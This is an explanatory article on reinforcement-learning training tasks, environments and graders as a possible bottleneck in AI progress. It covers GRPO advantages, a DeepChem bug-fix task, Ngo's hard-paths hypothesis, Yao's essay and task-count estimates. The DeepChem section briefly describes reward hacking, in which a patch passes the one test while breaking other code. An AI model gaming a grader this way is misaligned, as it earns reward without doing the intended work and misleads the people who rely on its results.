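# Training tasks and reinforcement-learning environments as a bottleneck in AI progress

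## What a training task, an environment and a grader are

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Large language models first go through a much longer stage in which they learn to predict text, and the model at the end of that stage is called the base model. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Laboratories have since widened the range of tasks and used increasing amounts of computing power on them.

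Researchers disagree about what now holds AI back. Some think that the learning methods are good enough but that well-made tasks to run them on are scarce. Others answer that computing power, base models and algorithms still limit progress, or that AI systems will soon write the tasks themselves. The argument depends on a few terms.

A *task* is an instruction to reach some goal from a given starting state, together with a way of scoring the attempt. The *environment* consists of the actions the model can take and the files, programs or simulated world that determine what those actions do. A *grader*, or verifier, gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. It can be a program, a suite of software tests, or a second model that judges the attempt against written criteria. One complete attempt is a *rollout*, and a model's *pass rate* on a task is the share of its rollouts that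 the grader accepts. When a program can check the result, training a model on the rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Environments vary widely. Barber and Denain describe a copy of the Airbnb website in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel in which it must build a pivot table. A mathematics problem needs almost no environment, since the model only has to write an answer.

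### One bug through one training step

Software repair is the easiest case to follow from start to finish. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of one of its tasks. The task concerns DeepChem, an open-source Python library for machine learning in chemistry. A user had built a dataset of ten rows and deleted the first, but the library still gave the dataset's size as ten.

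The task uses one commit, a saved version of the code that still contains the bug. The instruction is the user's bug report. The grader's short test repeats the user's steps and checks that the size comes out as nine, so it fails on the unrepaired code. The maintainers' repair, kept in the task file for reference, adds one line.

A training step begins when the software draws a batch of tasks (300 at a time in the first stage of this project) and opens ten copies of the environment for each. Every copy runs in its own container, an isolated part of a server with half a processor core and two gigabytes of memory. The model receives the bug report and works in turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and one command, and the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, runs the command and sends back the output. The model can use ordinary shell commands, search and open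 files, replace a range of lines, and end the attempt with a `submit` command. Other coding agents have similar tools. *SWE-AGILE* (2026), for example, lists a file editor, a search tool, a shell and a submit command.

All ten rollouts start from the same state, but they differ because the model picks each word with some randomness. One might reproduce the bug, find the faulty function and add the missing line within a dozen turns. Another might patch the wrong function, or repeat the same useless command until it hits the 40-turn limit.

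When a rollout ends, the grader runs the test on the repository as the model left it and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The model's own account of its work does not affect the score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. In the DeepChem task, the list of older tests that must keep passing is empty, so success depends only on the one new test. A patch that passed this test but broke something else would still count as a success. This allows reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended work.

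In the last step, the software works out how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group, then updates the model's weights so that the words and commands in the better rollouts become more probable and those in the worse ones less probable. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same credit. If a successful attempt followed a wrong lead before finding the bug, the update reinforces the wrong lead along with the fix, and only repetition over many tasks can separate the two. Golubev and colleagues count this among the method's main inefficiencies.

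The loop above still improved Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model that initially solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repository bugs, on the first try. Fine-tuning on its own successful attempts, which mainly taught it to format its commands properly, raised that to 20%. More than 100 rounds of the loop then raised it to 39%. Anthropic puts the best later models above 80%, but this gain came without a stronger model to copy from.

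### How a group of rollouts becomes a learning signal

The comparison inside a group has an exact form. Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and RLVR still relies on it more than on any other method, as Chaudhry (2026) notes in *Is It RL or Data?*. Golubev and colleagues use a variant, DAPO, that keeps the same core. For a group of $G$ rollouts on one task, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

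$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout's tokens and a negative one lowers it. The older method PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) needed a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

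The size of each change has a limit. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The update maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

averaged over tokens, where "clip" holds $\rho$ inside the stated range. With the first-stage settings of Golubev and colleagues, 0.2 and 0.3, a token in a good rollout earns nothing further once it has become 30% more likely than before, and a token in a bad rollout feels no further push once it has become 20% less likely.

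If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success is 0.75 from the mean and each failure is 0.25 from it. The average squared distance is therefore (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Each success gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. (This standard deviation divides by $G$, as in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026). Dividing by $G-1$ gives +1.62 and −0.54, but nothing below depends on the choice.) Rare outcomes weigh more, so a lone success among eight gets +2.65 and a lone failure gets −2.65.

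If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. If all eight succeed, every reward is 1 and so is the mean. Either way, the numerator is 0 for every rollout. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is exactly 0. The group contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which the update moves the weights, so the computing time used for the eight rollouts produces no learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, however many of the rollouts were wrong.

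Extra terms in the reward complicate this a little. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with every turn past the tenth. By their formula, ten failed attempts of different lengths would still differ in reward, but the model could learn from that difference only to fail in fewer turns.

How often a group comes out blank depends on the pass rate. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, all $G$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so the group holds at least one success with probability

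$$1-(1-p)^G$$

At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 15% for a group of 8 and about 73% for a group of 64. (Averaged over a set of problems, the same expression gives pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.) A useful group also needs at least one failure, which lowers the probability by $p^G$, a negligible amount except on tasks the model nearly always solves.

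The table gives the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure, for three group sizes used in practice. Chaudhry samples 8 rollouts per task, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and Shao and colleagues sampled 64.

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
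| 25% | 90% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 28% | 73% |

The four rows could describe one task attempted by four models. The task is nearly useless for training the weakest model, which would succeed once in a thousand attempts on average. A model that succeeds 25% of the time learns something from nine groups in ten. For a model at 98%, the task is nearly useless again, because most groups of eight contain no failure to learn from. Knowing that a task is "hard" or "easy" is therefore little help in judging its value for training unless we also know the model. Chaudhry applies this in an experiment by sorting problems according to how often the model about to be trained solved them in eight tries. Earlier work had sorted them by how many leading models could solve them. In a set of 100 problems of mixed difficulty, 73 produced both successes and failures. A GRPO group with the same results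 would have received no signal from the other 27.

A task's usefulness also changes as a single model trains. As the model's pass rate rises, a task it once always failed starts to provide a learning signal, then stops providing one when the model always solves it. A fixed stock of tasks therefore becomes less useful over time, which is one reason developers filter their pools by pass rate during training.

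### Why "environment" and "task" mean different things to different people

The vocabulary is not standard. In the classical theory, set out in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the environment is everything outside the agent. It includes the transition rules (the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action), the reward, and the states in which an attempt can start. Under this definition, the grader is part of the environment, and a task, as Barber and Denain point out, is one particular starting state. Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent because its computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Researchers still use this formalism for language models. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), for instance,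 puts the transition rules, the reward function and the distribution of starting states into a single formal object.

People who build training material for language models divide things up differently, and the DeepChem bug shows where the lines fall:

| Component | In the DeepChem example | Classical usage | Current usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition rules | Operating system, Python, the model's tools | Environment | Environment |
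| Starting state | The repository at the chosen commit | Environment | Task |
| Reward | Running the new test | Environment | Task, as its grader |

Even current usage is loose. In a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026), Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that hosts a public hub of environments, described an environment as supplying both a task and a world, and an agent as a model plus its harness. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, complain of inconsistent terminology. They distinguish what they call agentic reinforcement learning from the simplest training, in which the model sees one prompt, gives one answer, and the episode ends. In agentic reinforcement learning, each action changes the state of the world, and the model sees only part of that state. The DeepChem task is agentic because the model sees the output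 of its commands and has to infer the rest.

The definition of an environment matters most when people count them. An Excel clone may serve hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. Golubev and colleagues drew on a collection of 21,336 tasks from about 3,400 code repositories, which people could count as either 3,400 environments or 21,336. A claim that a laboratory trains on thousands of environments means little without a definition of "environment".

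### What "strong learning algorithms" means

The argument that tasks are the bottleneck usually starts from the premise that the learning algorithms are already strong. Strong here means that one recipe (sample rollouts, grade them, update the weights) improves a pretrained model on almost any task that a grader can score. The AI researcher Shunyu Yao wrote in his 2025 essay *The Second Half* that "RL finally works", by which he meant that it generalises across many kinds of task.

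The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek, whose researchers rewarded a base model only for correct final answers in the right format, with no human examples of reasoning to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers concluded in *DeepSeek-R1* that the key ingredients are hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. They had not yet applied the method at scale to software engineering, because grading took too long. Golubev and colleagues did so later the same year with a closely related algorithm, which gives some support to the idea that the method works there too.

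The qualifier "almost" is necessary because the recipe needs a grader, and the DeepSeek researchers name writing as a case where a dependable one is difficult to build. The recipe also needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. A network with random weights could type commands into the DeepChem repository almost indefinitely without passing the test, so every attempt in every group would fail. Training on text raises the pass rate above zero, so the strength comes from the algorithm and the base model together.

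### Three claims behind "tasks are the bottleneck"

A bottleneck is the input where a small increase would raise capability the most for its cost. People who say that tasks are the bottleneck can mean at least three things.

People who call environments a bottleneck may mean that nobody knows which tasks would produce general ability. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (Ngo, 2020) contrasts the "easy paths" hypothesis, that many environments would push a system towards artificial general intelligence, with the "hard paths" hypothesis, that such environments are rare. Ngo favours the latter. Chess, Go and StarCraft all demand advanced skill, but training on them did not produce general intelligence. If he is right, paying for more tasks of a familiar kind would help little, because developers don't know which tasks to build.

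A more practical complaint is that there are too few good tasks. Developers know roughly what they want, such as a realistic bug or a spreadsheet job with a reliable grader, but cannot get enough of it. One founder told Barber and Denain that "maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck", and said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. Each improvement in a model makes the shortage worse, because the model then passes some of the existing tasks too consistently to learn from them.

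Tasks can also be plentiful but faulty. Golubev and colleagues kept only 7,249 of their 21,336 tasks. Some of the rejected tasks were just too large or too complex, but others had tests that required names missing from the bug report, or tests that passed and failed at random over 50 runs of the same code. Anthropic describes a similar fault in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An instruction to write a script may omit the location, while the test checks for the file in one particular place. A capable model can fail such a task every time, and in training the result looks the same as for a task that is too hard. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all 100 of 100 attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. A grader that accepts wrong answers does more damage than a task the model always fails, because it gives the model a signal to learn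 from.

These claims call for different remedies, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For example, a laboratory might improve its models by fixing its graders, without adding any tasks, and still not know whether its tasks lead towards general ability.

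## The view that tasks decide what a system learns

In a post on the forum LessWrong dated 17 July 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made an early argument that nobody knows which tasks lead to general ability. He thought the training environment deserved more attention from people forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), who mostly looked at computing power and algorithms. He used "environment" for datasets as well as simulated worlds, so a large collection of web text counts as one. Some of the later disagreement stems from that usage.

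### From weak assumptions to rare environments

Every learning system has inductive biases, meaning assumptions in its design that favour certain solutions before it has seen any data. Ngo expected these to stay weak. He cited the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods that can use more computing power tend to beat methods with human knowledge built in. A network with weak biases could learn to compute almost any function, and its training environment mostly determines which one. For example, designers don't give a language model a separate network for each part of speech, so it has to learn grammar from its training text.

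Ngo's main evidence was that chess, Go and StarCraft had needed less general intelligence than people expected and had produced only narrow systems. He concluded that neural networks get very good at exactly what the feedback rewards, and that large ones can memorise even random feedback.

Developers can't simply reward generality instead. Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures performance on particular tasks, and Ngo saw no principled way to make it measure performance on tasks outside the training set. Machine learning can cope with new examples that resemble the training examples, but a general intelligence would have to handle tasks very unlike any it trained on. Regularisation (techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely) might help, but he thought nobody knew how much. It may have little to do with whatever lets humans do mathematics,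 which they never evolved to do.

If the environment determines what a system learns, and most environments produce only narrow skills, then environments that lead to general intelligence may be rare. Ngo called this plausible but said he was still very uncertain.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Ngo stated his two hypotheses in terms of a loss landscape. Picture every possible setting of a model's weights as a point on a map, where the height of the ground is the loss in a given environment. (For reinforcement learning, take the loss to be the average reward with its sign reversed.) Training moves downhill in small steps:

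$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_E(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $L_E$ is the loss in environment $E$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\nabla L_E$ points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest.

He then asks how much better a general intelligence would do in that environment than anything else. His post has no formula, but if $G$ is the set of weights that make the model generally intelligent, the advantage is

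$$\Delta_E = \min_{\theta \notin G} L_E(\theta) - \min_{\theta \in G} L_E(\theta)$$

When $\Delta_E$ is large, the lowest point on the map lies inside $G$, but training may not reach it. The slope may lead elsewhere, or into a local minimum, a hollow from which every small step goes up.

In these terms, the *easy paths* hypothesis requires many environments to offer both a large advantage and a favourable route. On the *hard paths* hypothesis, few do, even among those that combine many separate tasks. Most training would then produce only narrow, specialised skills unless the environment had features that prevented this. Ngo mentions competition among many agents, realistic simulation and certain kinds of human feedback as possible features of this kind.

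Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence were the best solution almost everywhere. Even if a general reasoner would eventually play better chess than any specialist, learning what a rook is worth probably reduces the loss faster early in training than learning to reason. If the same holds at each later step, training would produce an excellent specialist. The hypothesis also depends on the training method, because a perfect optimiser would go directly to the solution with the lowest loss. Ngo assumed something close to present-day gradient descent.

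### Why human evolution is weak evidence

Nobody designed the environment in which humans evolved, but Ngo argues that this isn't evidence that such an environment is easy to get right. Only generally intelligent creatures can raise the question, and any that do will find that their own ancestors' environment was good enough. They would find this whether suitable environments were common or extremely rare, so the observation can't favour either hypothesis.

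A close study of our ancestors could be informative even if it found nothing special. But Ngo lists many things that may have pushed humans towards general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, dexterous fingers and vocal ability. If all of them were needed together, a designer would have a lot to reproduce.

To get around the selection problem, Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which some animal species is given brains with as many neurons as ours, but the brains magically stay the same size and weight and use no energy. The animals' bodies stay as they are now, humans are kept away, and only the brains evolve for a hundred million years or so. Almost any species would gain new mental skills suited to its way of life. He expects that most would never do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many animals are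 too solitary to need much communication, and many can't handle complex tools.

One commenter restated this as a point about elephants, which are long-lived, social and large-brained but never became intelligent in the human way. Ngo corrected the wording to say that elephants *wouldn't* reach human-level intelligence under those conditions. That they *didn't* is hardly informative, because if they had, elephants would be asking the same question about primates. He also admitted that the thought experiment doesn't fully escape this selection problem. Other animals share much of our evolutionary history, so if something ancient such as sexual selection was essential, they have it too, but an artificial training environment might not.

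The thought experiment is a guess about an outcome that nobody can observe. It also differs from AI training in an important way, because language models' training data already contains human language and writing, which were among the hardest things for evolution to produce. Ngo himself made a similar point in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), where he noted that AI systems train from the start in a culture that accumulates knowledge, while chimpanzees evolved without one.

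### The replies to Ngo in 2020

One commenter on Ngo's post denied that environments were holding the field back. The commenter argued that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a simulator, and that a shortage of games was not why a single system struggled to master the standard set of 57 Atari games. OpenAI's Universe project, which turned many games and websites into environments, had failed despite having plenty of tasks. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its new language model, on less than one full pass through its text collection. The commenter doubted that researchers would ever have so much computing power that their main problem would be finding hard enough tasks to use it on.

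Ngo replied that progress on existing environments is weak evidence about what better environments could do. He conceded that the case for environments as a current bottleneck was much weaker, and said he was mainly thinking about the coming decades. He asked whether people would know what to train on to get much closer to AGI if the field suddenly had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms ten years ahead of their time. If not, he argued, environments would become a bottleneck unless someone worked on them in the meantime. The commenter's examples show that more tasks of the existing kinds would have added little in 2020, but they don't rule out that tasks of an unknown kind would have added a great deal.

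GPT-3 was a more serious problem for the argument. It was trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could do many things that nobody had specifically trained it to do. Shah wrote that the hard paths hypothesis was one of the main reasons he expected AGI later than many of his colleagues, but that GPT-3 had made him think a suitable environment might not be so hard to design. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought.

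The pseudonymous writer Gwern took the optimistic view much further in *Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that networks learn superficial patterns when models and datasets are small, but that sufficiently hard and rich problems force them to learn properly. On this view, intelligence comes from simple learning algorithms and diverse experience at large scale. The environment still matters, since the problems have to be hard and rich, but Gwern, unlike Ngo, treats such problems as easy to find.

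Another commenter, Steve, thought GPT-3 had the wrong architecture. GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that learns more from the same text than older designs do, so some future design might learn to reason from the text GPT-3 was trained on, even though GPT-3 had not. He suspected that no transformer would, however large. Ngo accepted that more powerful architectures might reason where transformers could not, but he didn't expect anyone to build one specifically biased towards reasoning. He compared GPT-3, which was fluent but arguably unable to reason, to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Each was evidence that its task didn't require general intelligence, though he thought the evidence from GPT-3 was significantly weaker. Shah broadly agreed with Ngo, but warned that nobody yet knew whether larger transformers would learn to reason.

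### Yao's recipe and the role of pretraining

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, published *The Second Half* in April 2025. He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what a model knows before reinforcement learning begins. For decades, he writes, researchers concentrated on the algorithm and treated the other two as fixed or minimal. AI research in general rewarded methods over tasks. For example, the paper that introduced the transformer had more than 160,000 citations, while the report behind its main translation benchmark had about 1,300.

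OpenAI first tried to improve the environments. It built Gym, a standard collection of games for reinforcement learning, and then World of Bits and Universe, which were meant to turn the internet and the computer into a game. It later trained systems that played the video game Dota and controlled a robotic hand, but it did not come close to a system that could use a computer, and skills from one domain did not carry over to another. In Yao's account, the systems lacked prior knowledge, which pretraining on text later supplied. Ngo's commenter had noted that Universe failed despite having so many tasks, and this explains why.

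Pretraining alone wasn't enough either. In 2019, Yao used GPT-2 to build an agent for text-based games. It needed millions of training steps to improve at one game and was no better at new ones. He thought people do better because they can stop and think. For example, they can reason that a dungeon is dangerous, so they should first find a weapon, which may be in a locked chest. He therefore proposed treating reasoning as an action that doesn't change the outside world.

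In classical theory, this looks like a bad idea. *The Second Half* illustrates it with two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average. Add $n$ empty boxes, and the average falls to

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000}{n+2}$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Possible trains of thought are like the empty boxes, since there is no end of them and most lead nowhere. Pretraining helps because the model no longer chooses at random: it has read a great many useful trains of thought and tends to produce similar ones. Yao apologises for not fully making sense of why this works. But once the priors are strong and reasoning is among the available actions, he says, the "RL algorithm might be the most trivial part".

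Other writers also give pretraining most of the credit. *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, from Interconnects, cites AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of learning from raw data to the bulk of a cake and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top. Wei's *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* says that once imitation has produced some successes, a model learns best from its own attempts. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that what is new about applying RLVR to language models is largely the need to avoid damaging their existing general abilities.

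Ngo and Yao agree that the learning algorithm gets too much attention, and their disagreement over pretraining is partly about definitions. Under Ngo's broad definition, web text is an environment and next-word prediction is a task, so the success of pretraining shows that the choice of environment matters a great deal. Yao classifies the same text under priors, outside reinforcement learning. Ngo also expected a long search for a route to general ability, while Yao thinks a general recipe has already been found. In Yao's view, a new method for one task might improve performance on it by 5%, while the next general reasoning model improves it by 30% without targeting that task.

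For Yao, the remaining question is what to use the recipe for. AI had beaten people at games and examinations without much visible effect on GDP, and *The Second Half* attributes this to tests that differ from real work. In a typical test an agent works alone, although a customer-service agent has to talk to the customer throughout. Tests also score each problem separately, although a software engineer gets better at solving problems by learning the codebase. Yao wants new tasks that remove such assumptions, but he mostly has evaluations in mind. The essay therefore supports the case for choosing goals carefully more directly than the claim that training tasks are scarce.

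### Shaping environments for robots

Robotics shows how much environment design matters when a learner has no pretraining to rely on. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, argue that the main obstacle to wider use of reinforcement learning is manual *environment shaping*, the changes engineers make to a simulated environment so that a robot can learn in it. These include denser rewards, simpler actions, selected observations and easier starting positions. Practitioners mostly leave the algorithm unchanged. For example, IsaacGymEnvs, a widely used suite of simulated robots, runs the PPO algorithm with default settings and small, simple networks.

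Park and colleagues write the engineers' job as two nested problems:

$$\max_f\ J(\pi^*;\,\mathcal{E}^{\text{test}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi\, J\big(\pi;\, f(\mathcal{E}^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the robot's rule for choosing actions, and $J$ measures its performance. The engineers start with unshaped environments $\mathcal{E}^{\text{ref}}$ and apply a set of changes $f$. Reinforcement learning solves the inner problem by finding the best policy in the shaped version. The engineers work on the outer problem by hand. They train a policy, watch it, adjust $f$ and try again. The final score comes from separate, unshaped environments $\mathcal{E}^{\text{test}}$, because a robot can do well in a shaped environment that no longer matches the original job.

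To measure how much the shaping contributes, Park and colleagues removed one element at a time for three simulated robots, retrained each robot, and scored it in a fully unshaped environment. Higher scores are better, but only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Change to the training environment | Robot hand | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all shaping kept) | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
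| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw motor commands as actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Entire simulator state as observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early end to failing attempts | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal | 141,155 | – | −2,516 |

Most of the removals greatly reduced performance, but the most important one differed between robots. Some of the human choices were also poor. The hand scored more than three times as high when it trained on a single goal. Ending failing attempts early made almost no difference to the four-legged robot, although the paper's text says that it helped all three robots.

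Engineers can't reliably fix these choices one at a time either. Park and colleagues simulated a search that improved the observations, then the actions, then the reward, and so on, and found that it could get stuck when further improvement required changing two to four elements at once. They also tested Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes candidate designs as code and refines the best ones over five rounds. On the four-legged robot, it roughly matched the human score of 0.973 when it designed only the reward (0.986), only the observations (0.967) or only the actions (0.982). When it designed the reward and observations together, its score fell to 0.196, and when it designed all three, GPT-4 produced no working code. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the failure is weak evidence about what current models could do.

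This supports Ngo's premise that the environment matters a lot, but not his conclusion that few environments lead to general intelligence, since each robot had only one narrow task to learn. It's also unclear from the results whether the environment or the algorithm causes poor learning in unshaped environments. An algorithm that learned well in them would make shaping unnecessary, and Park and colleagues accept better algorithms as one possible solution.

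Strong priors can also reduce the need for shaping. The robot hand learned nothing from a sparse reward, but DeepSeek's base model improved greatly with a similarly sparse one. After pretraining, the model already succeeded some of the time, so it had successes to learn from.

### What pretrained language models changed

The success of language models is strong evidence against Ngo's forecast that AGI would probably take longer than people otherwise expected. Ngo predicted this delay in good part because developers would need time to find a suitable environment, and web text turned out to be plentiful. The success is weaker evidence against the hard paths hypothesis, which concerns how rare good environments are. Their rarity doesn't matter much once developers find one they can afford, and how many others would have worked is still unknown.

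The evidence from chess, Go and StarCraft is weaker now as well. Those systems had no knowledge beyond their game. Reinforcement learning now starts from models with broad knowledge, so practice on a narrow task could improve skills the models use elsewhere. Ngo's examples can't show how often that happens.

Ngo has turned out to be more right than Steve about architecture. DeepSeek's base model was a transformer, and it could already solve some competition mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. Text prediction had therefore taught it some reasoning, which Ngo had doubted would happen. Training on a different task then brought out much more, as his argument would suggest, but reinforcement learning changed the learning rule as well as the task, so the improvement can't be credited to the task alone. Researchers also disagree about whether such training teaches anything new. Sun,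 Cao and colleagues describe earlier analyses in which models succeeded more often on the first try after reinforcement learning but solved no more problems when allowed many tries. They concluded from their own experiments that reinforcement learning can discover something new, but only with the right training. If it mostly made existing abilities more reliable, more of the models' ability would come from the text they were first trained on than the gains after reinforcement learning suggest.

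Developers still can't directly reward success on tasks outside the training set, and this is the part of the argument that has held up best. In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo says a system in a narrow domain can get by on memorised rules of thumb, while long tasks, scarce data or a wide range of environments require something more. *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training* applies the same worry to language-model agents. An agent that practises in tidy simulated systems with a single broken part may learn only to solve those exercises and fail in real systems where many services depend on one another.

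Text also covers mainly what people have already worked out. In *Research Statement*, written when GPT-4 was among the largest models, Yao observed that language agents succeeded mostly on tasks that humans had already explored and described. He proposed using internal rewards such as curiosity to move beyond imitation. DeepSeek moved beyond it by training on mathematics and coding problems that a program could check. With this approach, the choice of tasks matters again. Developers given Ngo's 10,000-fold increase in computing power today would know to train on text and then on whatever they could grade reliably, but they would know much less about which gradable tasks would most improve a model's general abilities.

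## The view that good tasks are now the scarce input

In the summer of 2025, Mechanize argued in three essays that AI laboratories would soon need far more and far better training tasks. Mechanize builds reinforcement-learning environments and sells them to those laboratories, so it would profit if they agreed. Each essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for a job. But Mechanize also gives most of the numbers it relies on, so readers can check them.

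*Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) includes the heading "Good RL environments are the bottleneck". It points out that AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training than GPT-3 did, yet could only play Go. Ngo had drawn a similar lesson from Go. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that low-paid contractors could teach models the basics, but that models now struggle with long, complicated jobs that only specialists know how to do well. An environment for training a model as an infrastructure engineer, for example, would need more than simple test cases, because it would have to test whether a system keeps running when one part fails, resists attack and copes with growing traffic.

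The Go comparison is good evidence that training data determines the range of things a system can do, but it doesn't show whether a laboratory today would gain more from better tasks or from more computing power. Mechanize's two calculations are more relevant to that question.

### How many tasks a very large run would need

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) say in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years to do them without a break. They estimate that the reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). Matching the compute of a leading laboratory's pretraining run would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much, and so about 6,000 years of tasks. They settle on 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude, and compare this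 with the human labour that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. These figures are for the time people would take to do the tasks, and building the tasks could take much more or much less time.

The assumptions are easier to see in symbols. If a run uses $N$ tasks, passes over them $E$ times, samples $G$ rollouts per task on each pass, and spends $L$ tokens per rollout at $c$ FLOP per token, its total computing work is

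$$C = N \cdot E \cdot G \cdot L \cdot c$$

If a person needs time $h$ for each task, the total human time is

$$H = N h = \frac{C\,h}{E \cdot G \cdot L \cdot c}$$

A thousandfold increase in $C$ requires a thousandfold increase in $H$ only if everything else stays the same. Barnett and colleagues say they hold the number of passes and the group size fixed, and that they have little data on either. The calculation also depends on a fixed number of tokens per minute of human work and a fixed amount of computation per token. Any of these could change a lot. Moving from 16 rollouts per task to 64 would reduce 6,000 years to 1,500, and using a model that needs twice as much computation per token would halve that to 750.

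The starting numbers are also wrong, though the error doesn't matter much. The figure of about 600,000 is the number of reasoning examples DeepSeek generated for a stage of supervised training, in which the model imitates worked answers. For reinforcement learning, the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. These total 80,000, not counting 66,000 general prompts with no checkable answer. DeepSeek's figures don't quite agree, however. R1-Zero, the version that learned by reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which *DeepSeek-R1* equates to 1.6 passes over the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions. At five minutes each, 80,000 to 208,000 questions would take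 between nine months and two years of human work.

But 6 × 10²³ FLOP also looks too high. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the usual rules of thumb give around 10²³ FLOP. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then be about 6,000 times larger, rather than 1,000, and would need roughly 5,000 to 12,000 years of tasks. Partly by luck, the two errors nearly cancel, so 10,000 years is still the right order of magnitude.

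The calculation shows that a laboratory would need vastly more tasks than DeepSeek had if it spent a pretraining-sized budget on reinforcement learning in the way DeepSeek did. Barnett and colleagues also expect that training on thousands of varied environments would produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks, as training on varied text did for GPT-3. The calculation is not evidence for or against that forecast.

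### Why a cheap task might waste computing power

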